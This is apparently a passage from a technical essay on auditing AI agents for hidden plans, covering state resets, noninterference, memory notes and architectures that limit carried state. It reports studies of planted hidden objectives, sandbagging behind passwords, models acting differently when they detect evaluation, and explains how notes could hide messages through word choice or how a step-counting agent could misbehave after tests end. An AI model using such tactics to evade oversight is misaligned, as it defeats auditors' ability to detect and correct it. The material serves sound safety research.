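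The reset makes the table meaningful. The machine takes the same path from the same starting point, so every cell in a row describes the same state. Without a reset, the auditor would fill in cells in the same row from different states.

Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, showed how to learn a machine's behaviour without resetting it. If the machine gives the same outputs to a homing sequence on two occasions, it ends in the same state both times. In the linen example, the robot remembers west whenever it has just answered "no" about the east store. The auditor can therefore ask that question before every experiment and keep a separate table for each answer. Rivest and Schapire's algorithm also finds a homing sequence as it runs, since one can't be known in advance for an unknown machine. It succeeds with any chosen probability below 1, in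 time polynomial in the size of the machine and the length of the longest counterexample.

*Inferring Finite State Machines Without Reset Using State Identification Sequences* describes a later method that also needs no reset, but the tester must supply an upper limit on the number of states and a set of sequences that tell the states apart.

None of this solves the combination lock problem. Both L* and Rivest and Schapire's algorithm rely on a teacher that can detect when a proposed machine is wrong, and no such teacher exists for an unfamiliar agent. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* notes that testers usually replace the teacher with conformance tests. The number of tests needed then again grows exponentially with the number of extra states. Ron and Rubinfeld replace the teacher with a long random walk, which works only if the walk reaches every state.

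Learning without a reset also requires that the machine can return to states it has left. An agent with a one-way switch, such as the bit b that permanently changes a robot's policy, breaks this condition. Once a test flips the switch, the auditor can learn everything about the new policy but nothing more about the old one. Similarly, Yannakakis notes that a conformance test without a reset can establish that the machine matches the specification and which state it ends in, but in general not which state it started in. The result applies to the robot that has just finished the tests, but a new robot of the same model may start in a different state.

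Agents that choose at random need repeated tests. Yannakakis notes that repeating tests will eventually reveal any fault if the machine's choices are random and the tester can reset it. If the machine instead makes whatever choices best hide the fault, testing becomes a game against an opponent, and the tester may have no winning strategy.

### The rule of three and what carried state does to it

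Most auditors will settle for an upper limit on the agent's failure rate. The 299 clean tests needed to exclude a 1% failure rate are an example of the rule of three. If an agent completes n independent episodes without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Three million clean episodes therefore support a limit of about one in a million. This limit applies only to episodes like those in the test, so it doesn't cover someone who knows the combination of the lock and can open the drug cupboard every time, however rarely random observations would open it.

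Episodes from the same agent are not independent if it carries state between them. Suppose each robot settles into a good or a bad state in its first minute and stays there, and a robot in the bad state fails in every episode. An auditor who watches 30 robots for ten episodes each and sees no failures has 300 clean episodes but only 30 independent results. The upper limit on the share of bad robots is therefore about 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent results would give. Watching a single robot for 300 episodes gives only one independent result, and even if 95% of all robots were bad, one in 20 would pass that test.

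Testing is even harder when a cue affects behaviour only after a delay. Suppose one robot in ten picks up a cue on its first day that makes it misbehave from the second week on. Week-long tests will miss the problem, however many robots the auditor includes, because the misbehaviour starts only after the tests end.

The auditor can repair the calculation by counting whole runs instead of episodes. Each run has to start independently and last as long as the agent will operate in use. If robots work for 1,000 episodes between resets, establishing a 1% upper limit on the share that ever fail takes 300 runs, or 300,000 episodes. Resetting the state before every episode requires far fewer episodes and can make them independent, if nothing else carries over. But the result is then little evidence about a robot that keeps its state.

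### Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Researchers have tested auditors by planting a behaviour in a language model and asking them to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams of human auditors detected the objective.

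Four teams and one model allow few comparisons, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter every user, while others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any guess was right.

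| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| The last three tools without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
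| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best results came from giving the model many varied inputs rather than looking inside it. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by three to four percentage points for models with stronger training against confessing.

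This result partly reflects the investigator's ability. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming tests, and the internal evidence pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same tools.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether human auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides abilities it has. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had been given odd but harmless habits. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. They had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their internal activity, but could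 not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones.

The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, without anyone having to find the password. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that training may work less well on a model that underperforms to pursue its own goals.

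These models differ from recurrent agents in ways that matter for an audit. Their planted behaviours are in the weights, and their internal state doesn't carry over between conversations. Auditors can therefore reset them perfectly, as often as they like, by starting a new conversation. Within a conversation, the text is a record that the auditor can read. The models can also answer questions about themselves, whereas a robot controller that outputs only motor commands cannot. The audits are therefore direct evidence about finding goals and habits fixed by training, but only indirect evidence about finding a plan that one agent picked up recently.

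One of the planted behaviours does depend on history, since the model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this escalation directly, but the investigator mistook it for ordinary flattery. An auditor can apparently miss a change over time even with a written description of it.

### Recognising a test and aiming one

Behavioural tests assume that the agent acts in the test as it would in use. Taylor and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which leading language models showed awareness that they were being evaluated and behaved differently as a result. A model that does this could pass any number of tests, and the rule of three would bound only its failure rate when it believes it is being tested.

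A recurrent agent can produce the same effect without being aware of the test. Suppose an auditor resets a robot before every test and stops each test after 1,000 steps. A robot that counts its steps since the last reset, which takes ten bits, could behave well for the first 1,000 steps and change at the next one, so the auditor would never see the change. A laboratory may also have cleaner floors and fewer people than a hospital, and a few hours of observing these subtler differences could leave a trace in the hidden state that affects what the robot does.

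Auditors can make this harder by replaying recordings from real use. If they have access to the hidden state, they can also save states from robots at work and start tests from those. A robot that has already counted past 1,000, or seen five of the six observations in a cue, then starts the test with that history, so the auditor doesn't have to recreate it by luck.

Access to the state also allows targeted tests. In the combination lock, an auditor who can see the robot's counter needs at most 60 tries instead of a million. At the first step, nine of the ten observations leave the counter at zero and one moves it to one. Once the auditor finds that observation, they try all ten again for the next step, and so on for six steps. A real hidden state changes with every observation for many reasons, so the auditor would have to work out which change represents progress, but even a rough guess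 could greatly shorten the search.

Sheshadri and colleagues found some support for this in one of their models, which was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With ordinary chat, the investigator discovered this scepticism in one run out of 16. When it could also see which features were active inside the model, it found some related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. However, two of the tools that used only varied prompts succeeded in 15, so the questions could also be aimed without internal evidence.

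The model's own output can also reveal the cue. Another planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped to find it. But when the investigator made the model write the user's messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. If a recurrent agent has learned to predict its next observations, an auditor could similarly let it generate them and look for unusual sequences.

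A lead of this kind can also be false. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time investigating those faults. An auditor should therefore feed a suspected cue to an unmodified copy of the agent and see whether the behaviour appears.

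## Erasing the state between episodes

An auditor can erase a plan stored in an agent's hidden state without finding it first. Overwriting every number in the state removes whatever those numbers represented, even if nobody can interpret them or divide them into memory and computation. The auditor doesn't need the labels a probe requires or the right cue for a behavioural test. Resetting the state between episodes therefore stops the plan from carrying over, as long as nothing else carries information into the next episode.

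### The guarantee and its proof

Let c be the values of all the carriers when a second episode begins, including the hidden state, the weights, any files and the agent's surroundings. Let x be everything that enters the episode from outside, such as new instructions, passers-by and random draws. Each observation, hidden state and action follows from c, x and the steps before it, so the whole course of the episode is a function of the two:

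B₂ = Φ(c, x)

Write R₁ for the complete record of the first episode. Suppose the operator returns every carrier to a fixed value c₀, and x is statistically independent of R₁. Then for any course of events b and any record r,

Pr(B₂ = b | R₁ = r) = Pr(Φ(c₀, x) = b | R₁ = r) = Pr(Φ(c₀, x) = b)

The first equality uses the reset, and the second uses the independence of x. The last expression doesn't contain r, so nothing the agent learned or decided in the first episode affects the probability of any event in the second.

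The proof assumes nothing about Φ. The network can be any size and can mix memory with computation in any way, and its builder may have trained it to hide its plans.

However, the result shows only that the second episode doesn't depend on the first. An agent can still have a plan in both, because if c₀ contains a plan, every episode begins with it. This could happen if a developer wanted to spare a robot a slow start and used a state saved from a robot already at work as the "fixed value".

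### Noninterference

Computer security has a closely related idea. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference, which holds between two groups of users if nothing the first group does can change what the second group observes. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a machine that receives a sequence of actions α. A function called purge deletes every action by users who must not interfere with the observer. The machine is secure if, for every α and whatever the observer does next,

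output after α = output after purge(α)

If a hospital robot is reset between its Monday and Tuesday shifts, purging means deleting Monday's inputs but keeping the reset. Given the same inputs on Tuesday, the robot must act exactly as it would have if it had received no inputs on Monday.

Nobody can check every sequence, so Goguen and Meseguer later proved an "unwinding theorem", which replaces the condition on sequences with conditions on single steps. In Rushby's version, the analyst decides which states count as alike for a given observer and then shows three things:

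1. States that are alike give the observer the same outputs.
2. States that are alike remain alike after the same action.
3. An action by someone who must not interfere leads to a state that is like the old one.

Induction on the length of the sequence then proves security. To apply this to the robot, we treat all Monday states as alike, and states after the reset as alike only if they are identical. Monday's inputs only turn one Monday state into another, so they satisfy the third condition. After the reset, identical states with identical inputs stay identical and give the same outputs. That leaves only the reset to check, which must turn every possible Monday state into the same starting state. The argument fails if a Monday message waits in a queue and reaches the robot on Tuesday.

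Rushby prefers noninterference to older security rules because those rules described a mechanism, and a system could follow them fully while being obviously insecure. "Clear the hidden state after every shift" is such a rule. A developer could obey it and still leave Monday's plan in a file. A noninterference rule, which would require that Tuesday's behaviour not depend on Monday's events, would cover the file too.

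The 1982 model also makes three assumptions, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference*: the initial state contains nothing sensitive, information enters only through commands, and people can obtain it only through outputs. A plan hidden in c₀ would violate the first. To satisfy the second, an auditor has to count everything the robot senses as a command.

### Residue in forgotten places

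Operating systems had the problem of leftover state long before recurrent agents did. The National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide*, written for US government evaluations of computer products, traces the rule against leftover data to security tests between about 1969 and 1973. Testers found that systems typically did not clear a user's working memory, or "scratch space", at the end of a session. The next user to receive that memory could read its contents, either by accident or by searching it deliberately. The ATIS glossary entry *object reuse* quotes the resulting requirement that reassigned storage contain no residual data.

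To meet this requirement, the guide recommends listing every object that users can see and then working out which lower-level objects store its contents. It calls this the critical step. Designers commonly forget registers that are new to the product or that programmers seldom use. A cache can also return part of a file after the file's owner has deleted it.

An agent's software can similarly hold state that is easy to forget to erase. It may keep a buffer of recent camera frames, or running averages that it uses to scale new observations. A pseudo-random number generator also has a state, and if it isn't reset, its position depends on how many numbers it generated in the last episode. The next episode would then depend on the length of the last one, though the agent probably can't exploit this.

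The guide allows a system to clear storage either when one user gives it up or before the next user receives it. If the system waits, it has to prevent anyone from reading the old contents in the meantime. For an agent, the advantage of waiting is that the auditor can copy the old hidden state for inspection before the operator erases it.

NIST, the US standards institute, includes a current version of the rule in its catalogue of security controls. The rule also covers encrypted information, so it suits a hidden state that nobody can interpret. But it excludes components with only one user or role, and a robot that serves the same ward every day might count as such a component. It also excludes covert channels, in which a program deliberately uses a shared resource to pass information it is not allowed to pass. An auditor worried about a plan would have to include both cases.

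Checking that a reset was complete is much easier than checking whether an agent has a plan. An auditor with access to the agent's internals can compare the hidden state, weights and files byte by byte with reference copies, without having to interpret them. An auditor without that access can run the same second episode after two very different first episodes, keeping the inputs and random draws the same. If the agent acts differently in the two runs, some information survived the reset. Identical behaviour in a few such tests is only weak evidence of a full reset, because surviving information might affect behaviour only when a rare cue appears.

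### Weights and notes

The weights remain fixed only if training has stopped. If a company trains its robot overnight on Monday's recordings, Tuesday's robot has different weights, and clearing its hidden state won't undo the change. Restoring the old weights would, but the company would lose whatever the training had improved. Monday's results can also affect Tuesday's behavior if the company uses them to choose among several robots, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, even if it resets each robot perfectly.

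Many language-model agents combine a reset with files intended to survive it. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent's context resets between sessions, but it keeps a folder of text files, which from the second session onwards contains whatever the agent last wrote. The instructions tell the agent that one file is meant to guide future behaviour, and that the future reader will have none of the present context. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces similar instructions, which tell the agent to write down anything it wants to remember because "mental notes" don't survive a restart. They also tell it to open its long-term memory file only in private chats with its own user. That rule protects the user's privacy, but the same agent may so have different memories in different conversations, and an audit in a group chat would miss the file's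 influence.

Such notes can carry a goal even if every conversation behind them was harmless. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), language models wrote notes on benign interactions and later faced scenarios where they could act unsafely. Every model took more unsafe actions with its notes than with no memory. With notes, the rate ranged from about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 5% for Claude Fable 5. In one condition, the user had said "you should prioritize speed here", where "here" limited the request to one occasion. A judge still classified 77% to 99% of the resulting notes, depending on the model, as standing goals.

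*The Memory Trap* gives little support for keeping only the notes that look narrow in scope. Notes rated at the two narrowest levels still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes at level 4. Deleting all the notes would be safer, but the agent would also lose its legitimate memories.

### The environment as memory

An agent can also leave information in its surroundings, and it doesn't need a hidden state or any intention to do so. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, call an observation o an artifact if seeing it proves that the agent made some different observation o′ earlier:

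Pr(the agent saw o′ earlier | it sees o now) = 1

In an example from Martin and colleagues, a reader folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded page, she knows that she saw it unfolded before. They prove that if a history contains an artifact like the folded page, at least one observation can be deleted from the history without making the next observation harder to predict, so the agent doesn't have to remember what it can learn from the artifact.

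They then tested whether learning agents benefit from this. The agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal, could see only the nine cells around them, and chose each action from their current observation alone. A simple linear agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, linear agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. Even a path produced by random moves helped, probably because it made places easier to tell apart.

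In the experiment most relevant to resets, the path was the agent's own trail, which gradually faded. With 256 weights per action, an agent that could see its trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one. The agents received no reward for leaving or following a trail. The evidence is limited because the effect was statistically clear at only one agent size. The weights were also changing throughout, so the trail wasn't the only thing carrying information forward. Still, such an agent has no hidden state, so a hidden-state reset would achieve nothing.

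Whether a trail reaches the next episode depends on how quickly it fades and whether anyone clears it. An operator can restore a simulated grid exactly, but would struggle to do the same for a hospital. A useful trace can be small, as with the robot arm that set heavier objects down a few millimetres further forward. Moving the robot to another ward doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a robot with the same weights worked there the day before, the moved robot may be able to use those traces just as well as its own.

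People carry information between episodes too. A nurse who had trouble with the robot on Monday may give it different instructions on Tuesday, so x is no longer independent of R₁. The same can happen if the robot influences when its episode ends. If it finishes early and the operator starts the next episode at once, the robot meets the afternoon staff instead of the night staff, so the timing alone carries an effect across the reset.

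### Plans that return after a reset

As the Sokoban agents showed, a reset cannot stop an agent from making the same plan again. The guarantee still holds, though. If a robot's weights make it go to the charger whenever the ward is empty, it will go there every Friday the ward is empty, even after a full reset on Thursday night, but the trip doesn't depend on anything that happened on Thursday.

Goals in the weights can also allow a very small trace in the environment to carry a plan across a reset. Suppose a robot has learned in training to put spare keys behind the linen cupboard and to look there at the start of each shift. After a reset, it has no memory of hiding a key, but it still looks behind the cupboard and finds one. Both habits are stored in the weights, so only the key has to remain in the environment. To prevent this, an operator has to remove the key as well as erase the state.

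### Keeping the record and deleting the plan

A full reset also deletes everything useful the agent has learned, so an operator may want a partial reset that removes the plan and keeps the record. Inseparability matters most here. A partial reset is a rule ρ that turns the old hidden state h into a new one, ρ(h). It has to preserve differences in facts between states and remove differences in plans.

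The T-maze agent cannot meet these requirements together, because its single bit is both its memory of the cue and its choice of turn. If ρ("up") = ρ("down"), the agent has lost the cue, and if they differ, the bit still selects the turn.

Separability helps the operator remove a plan, but doesn't guarantee that the plan stays removed. Suppose the robot's state divides into a record m and scratch work w, and the operator sets w to zero. The record still contains the charger's position and the ward's quiet hours. If the robot worked out its plan from those facts, it can do so again with a little more computation. The plan stays away only if it depended on something now missing, such as a particular random draw or a fact the operator deleted. Erasing w doesn't even interrupt a decision already stored in m, such as the T-maze bit.

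Partial resets are also harder to verify. To check a full reset, the auditor only has to compare the new state with c₀. After a partial reset, the auditor has to show that the part left in place contains no plan. That requires interpreting the state, which the reset was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Periodic resets and rebuilding from logs

Another option is to clear the hidden state every k steps, including during an episode. The state can then depend on at most the last k observations. A plan can therefore lie dormant in the state for at most k steps, though the resets do not limit how much damage it can do when it is carried out. If k is five, a combination lock that needs six observations in a row can never open, but a reset every 1,000 steps would hardly hinder the same lock.

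A fixed timetable also makes the agent's memory uneven. If the robot learns the linen's location one step before a reset, it forgets it almost immediately, but if it learns it just after a reset, it remembers it for nearly k steps. The operator can avoid this by recomputing the state from the last k observations at every step, which takes about k times as much computation.

The operator can also reset the state to c₀ and rebuild it from an approved log, which is a selection of past observations that the agent processes before it resumes work. Information from the earlier episode can then reach the later one through the hidden state only if it is in the log. Rushby calls this kind of security policy channel control. In his main example, a device encrypts messages before sending them to a network. Information may pass from the side with readable messages to the network side only through the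 encryption unit or through a bypass for the address headers. The policy fixes the permitted routes, and Rushby notes that specifying what the components on those routes must do is a separate problem.

Approving a log raises the same problem. A complete log, like replay, restores any plan that came from the logged inputs, and a shorter log also restores the plan if it includes the facts that led to it. In the game with two levers, an agent soon learns which lever pays. A log with the single entry "the left lever paid" restores both that knowledge and the plan to keep pulling left. That plan is harmless, but a log entry about the charger can restore an unwanted one in the same way.

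The auditor can find out what causes a plan by rebuilding the state repeatedly, leaving out a different entry each time, and checking whether the plan returns. This may take many trials if several entries are each enough to produce the plan.

The form of the log may also matter. In *The Memory Trap*, models took fewer unsafe actions when given the raw transcript of an interaction than when given their own notes on it in 57 of 58 comparisons. The exception was Sonnet 4.6 in one category of coding tasks, where both rates were 73%. This suggests rebuilding the agent's state from original records rather than its own summaries, although a transcript can also contain the cue for a plan. The agent also has some influence over the original records, because its actions determine what it observes.

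| Method | What the hidden state can bring from the past | What the agent loses | How a plan can survive in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset between episodes | Nothing from earlier episodes | All memory of earlier episodes | The weights produce it again |
| Reset every k steps | At most the last k observations | Anything older than that | It needs fewer than k steps, or the weights produce it again |
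| Partial reset | Whatever the rule leaves in place | Whatever the rule removes | The remaining part contains it or the facts behind it |
| Clearing and rebuilding | Only what is in the approved log | Anything left out of the log | The log contains the facts or the cue behind it |

None of these methods affects notes or changes to the surroundings.

### The price of forgetting

In some tasks, resetting an agent's internal state barely affects its performance. *HRM-Agent* compared maze agents that kept their internal state from one move to the next with agents that reset it before every move. One maze had four rooms joined by four doorways. One doorway was closed at any given time, and which one could change during an episode. The other maze had a new layout in each episode, with up to five doors that opened and closed at random. After enough training, both kinds of agent reached the goal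 in about 99% of episodes, by routes close to the shortest possible.

Keeping the state mainly saved time. In the random maze, agents that carried their state learned to reach the goal by efficient routes sooner in four of five training runs. Their internal computation also settled faster in this maze, even when a door had just changed. The researchers interpret the smaller change in the state as a sign that successive plans were more consistent. They warn that settling quickly could be harmful if it stops an agent from considering alternatives early in training.

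These mazes probably make resets look less harmful than they usually are. The agent could see the whole maze, its own position and the goal at every move, so a reset erased its reasoning but no facts that it couldn't observe again. It also had several rounds of internal computation before each move, so it had time to plan again. The experiment didn't test memory across episodes, because even the agents that carried their state began each episode from a random vector.

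The loss in performance from erasing the state is easy to calculate when the agent can't observe the past again. In the two-lever game, an agent that remembers its first result wins 9.5 rewards in ten pulls on average. If an operator erases its state before every pull, each pull is a guess and the average falls to 5. In the T-maze, a reset anywhere in the corridor leaves the agent with an even chance of turning the wrong way. The blind navigation agents kept improving until they could use about 1,000 past observations, so they would perform worse if they were reset at much shorter intervals.

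Forgetting can also be dangerous. Suppose a nurse tells the robot once, in the morning, to keep out of room 4 until evening. A reset at noon erases the instruction along with any unwanted plan, and nothing the robot sees at the door will replace it. Someone would have to put the instruction in the approved log before the reset.

An agent may also behave badly just after a reset because the blank state is unfamiliar. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019) describes this problem in training. Its agent, R2D2, learned from short stretches of recorded play, many starting mid-game, and the network needed a hidden state to begin each one. Starting from zeros was simple, but the agent that made the recording had not had a blank state at that point. Saving the agent's state with the recording was another option, but saved states became outdated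 as the weights changed.

Their remedy was a "burn-in", in which the network first processed the opening part of the stretch only to build up its state, and then learned from the rest. Burn-in reduced the errors caused by a blank start. Using saved states reduced them more, and combining the two worked best. R2D2 became the first agent to exceed human-level scores in 52 of 57 Atari games.

Burn-in rebuilds state from a log, so the same idea could help an operator who has to clear a robot's state in the middle of a shift. The robot could process the last few minutes of approved observations before the operator lets it move. But this would not restore anything from before those minutes, such as an instruction given that morning.

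## Architectures that limit or expose what is carried

An operator who rebuilds an agent's state from an approved log after every reset could go further and use an agent that keeps only a log. The developer has to choose this design before any audit begins. Other designs put memory in its own module, make the carried state very small, or have the agent write its memories in ordinary language.

### An explicit log

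Since a log and a memoryless function can together imitate any recurrent agent, a developer gives up no behaviour in principle by building

aₜ = q(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The function q starts afresh at every step, so everything the agent carries internally from one step to the next is in the log, where an auditor can read it. Language models built on the transformer, a network that processes all its earlier text through attention, come close to this design. They keep intermediate results to save time, but the text and the weights determine these results, so an auditor can discard and recompute them.

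In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) worked out how much reasoning a design can do without a person being able to read it. They treat a whole run as one circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and mark the values that a person can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between readable values, where each operation needs the result of the one before. For example, a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 9. The first layer multiplies and applies its activation function (2 operations in a row), the second multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs and applies its function (4), and the output multiplies and adds (3).

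For a transformer with L layers of D numbers each, reading T tokens (word pieces), the depth grows like

L(log T + log D)

If the network instead passes a hidden state from token to token, it grows like

(L + T) log D

For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the upper bound on the chain is 4,370 + 8 log₂T operations for a text of T tokens, or 4,490 at 32,768 tokens. Doubling the text adds only eight operations to this bound, whereas doubling a long text roughly doubles the chain in the recurrent network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound for a persistent memory that nobody can read, because any amount of earlier computation may have produced the memory's contents.

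An agent that keeps its memory in a log has to repeat work. If it rereads the whole log at each of 10,000 steps, it reads about 50 million entries in total, while a recurrent agent processes 10,000. Storing intermediate results avoids much of this work, but attention still has to compare each new entry with all the earlier ones. Shortening the log limits the work, but the agent forgets whatever was removed.

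A readable log doesn't make q easy to verify, either. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists transformers among the open problems, because attention breaks the piecewise-linear form that many verification tools assume and the length of the history varies. An agent can also leave itself messages through its own actions. For example, anyone can read in the log that a robot passed a bed on the left, but only q determines whether that will affect what the robot does on Friday.

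### Separate modules for memory and processing

The dual network that Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained to add numbers has a recurrent layer h, meant as memory, and a second layer c, meant for processing:

hₜ = tanh(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + noise + b)

cₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + W₄hₜ + b′)

Here xₜ is the input, the W's are weights and the b's are constants. The network computes its answer from c and carries only h to the next step.

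Two features of training helped to keep the layers to their roles. The noise grew with a unit's activity, which pushed the recurrent units towards clear on-or-off values. Training also penalised large weights into, within and out of h, but not those from the input to c, so any calculation that c could do from the current digits incurred a smaller penalty there. In binary addition, the simple network, which had no second layer, had to use a recurrent unit for the "exclusive or" of the digits, even though later steps did not need that value.

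The wiring alone does not enforce this division. For small values, tanh(z) is nearly z, so if W₃ is zero and W₄ is small, a wide enough c passes on a scaled-down copy of h, which the output weights can scale up again. The dual network then behaves like the simple one, with all the arithmetic in the layer labelled "memory". A developer who changes the penalty or the task could get such a network without changing the wiring. Even a module that stores only the information needed later can store a decision, like the T-maze agent's bit.

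To make the label binding, the developer has to restrict what may write to the memory. One way is to train the memory module only to predict observations, then freeze its weights before training on reward starts. Reward then can't change how the module stores information, though the agent can still learn to take actions that leave a useful record in it.

A module trained without regard to the task also has to keep facts that may never matter. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained agents to identify an object's mass, which had no bearing on the expert's choices. Putting the mass in the same code as the task information interfered with the task. Giving it a separate code restored success to between 0.90 and 0.97 but added 4.1 to 6.0 bits.

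### A narrow carrier

A carrier of b bits has at most 2ᵇ states. If nothing else crosses a boundary, the agent can continue in at most 2ᵇ different ways, given the same weights, surroundings and later inputs (including any random draws).

At the other extreme, the Sokoban agent DRC(3,3) carries 19,200 numbers, because each of its three layers has 32 channels on a 10 by 10 board and an LSTM carries two numbers for each unit. At 32 bits each, that is 614,400 bits. Encoding a route of 50 moves in four directions takes only 100 bits, and an 8-bit carrier could hold four such moves.

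The carrier's capacity limits how many different plans the agent can bring across the boundary, but not how complicated or harmful each one is. One bit can select a complete policy in the weights. An agent with a small carrier can also wait a long time for a cue. The six states of the combination lock fit in three bits, and a counter that reaches a million needs only 20.

An auditor can check every state of an agent that carries only a few bits from one step to the next. Suppose a deterministic robot carries only three bits and sorts what it sees into ten kinds of observation. The auditor can put it in each of its eight states, show it each kind of observation, and record the action and the next state. Those 80 trials give a complete description of the robot's behavior. With 20 bits, the full check takes about ten million trials, and with camera images instead of ten kinds of observation,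 it is infeasible.

It is hard to limit what an agent carries to only the information its task requires. A code with just enough values for Li and colleagues' robot arm before the grasp has one bit more than the arm needs afterwards. Narrow codes are also hard to train over long delays, as the failures of the 16-value code after 100 steps showed.

### Memory written in ordinary language

Notes in English have far more capacity than a three-bit code, but anyone can read them. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets out when text should count as a readable point in a computation. The model must first have been trained on material that people understand, and its output may not gain new symbols or vectors that people can't understand. Developers may not retrain it to treat words as a code for another kind of data, or adjust the words by passing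 error signals backwards through them, as they do with a hidden state.

A developer can apply this standard before training starts because Sheffield and colleagues count text even if later reinforcement learning has made it illegible. Their measure shows how much hidden reasoning an architecture permits, but someone still has to check whether the text makes sense. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

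A model's opaque depth can depend heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that produces text by revising a draft over 48 steps, passing both draft words and vectors from one step to the next. The model's opaque depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can interpret what passes between the steps, and roughly 48 times as large if they can't.

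Even fluent text can carry more than its plain meaning. If a note has 20 places where either of two wordings would do, the choice of wordings can carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages. A signal that switches a behavior on or off needs only one such place, such as "a nurse asked" instead of "the nurse asked". Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hide messages in its text by imitating another model that does more of its reasoning where it can't be seen.

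A note can also mislead without any hidden code. Someone reading only the notes in *The Memory Trap* could not have told which standing goals the user had never requested.

An operator could have a different model paraphrase every note, which would scramble most codes based on wording but might lose an important detail. Replacing the notes with a fixed form is stricter. A form with five fields and eight options per field holds only 15 bits, and each option has a stated meaning. Training may still give "priority: high" an unstated meaning, so the auditor should change one field at a time and check whether the agent responds as the form implies.

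### Extracting a small machine from a trained network

An auditor can try to replace the hidden state of an ordinary, already trained recurrent network with a short list of states. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this with a quantised bottleneck, which is a pair of small networks. The first compresses the hidden state into B units and rounds each to −1, 0 or +1, and the second rebuilds the hidden state from the rounded values. They trained the bottleneck on recorded hidden states, inserted it into the agent's recurrent loop, and trained the modified agent a little further if its choices no longer matched the original's. A second bottleneck did the same for observations.

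The hidden state can now take at most 3ᴮ values, and usually takes far fewer. Suppose a T-maze agent with B = 2 produces these codes in its recorded runs:

| Code | When it occurs | Action | Next code in the corridor | Next code at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | Just after the cue "up" | Forward | (+1, +1) | (0, +1) |
| (+1, +1) | Later in the corridor, after "up" | Forward | (+1, +1) | (0, +1) |
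| (−1, 0) | Just after the cue "down" | Forward | (−1, +1) | (0, −1) |
| (−1, +1) | Later in the corridor, after "down" | Forward | (−1, +1) | (0, −1) |
| (0, +1) | At the junction, after "up" | Turn up | Run ends | Run ends |
| (0, −1) | At the junction, after "down" | Turn down | Run ends | Run ends |

The next step is minimisation, which merges states that lead to the same actions whatever inputs follow. The first two rows have the same action and the same next codes, so they merge into one state, "remembers up". The next two rows merge into "remembers down". This leaves four states plus the starting state.

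The finished table shows whether the agent uses memory. Here the junction leads to different states depending on the state before it, so the agent uses memory. If each observation always led to the same next state, the agent would only be reacting to what it observes. If the next state never depended on the observation, the agent would be following a fixed sequence. Koul and colleagues first built artificial tasks for each type of agent and recovered the correct minimal machine in 11 of 12 cases.

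They then found all three types among agents that played Atari games. For Pong, the bottleneck produced about 380 codes, which reduced to three or four states. The three-state machine has one state per action, and the current observation alone determines the next state, so the machine keeps no memory of the past. The Bowling agent ignored the screen and played an opening sequence followed by a loop, which was not obvious from watching it. These findings cover only the situations in the recordings. For example, the T-maze table has no entry for a second cue in the middle of the corridor, and such a cue could trigger a dormant plan.

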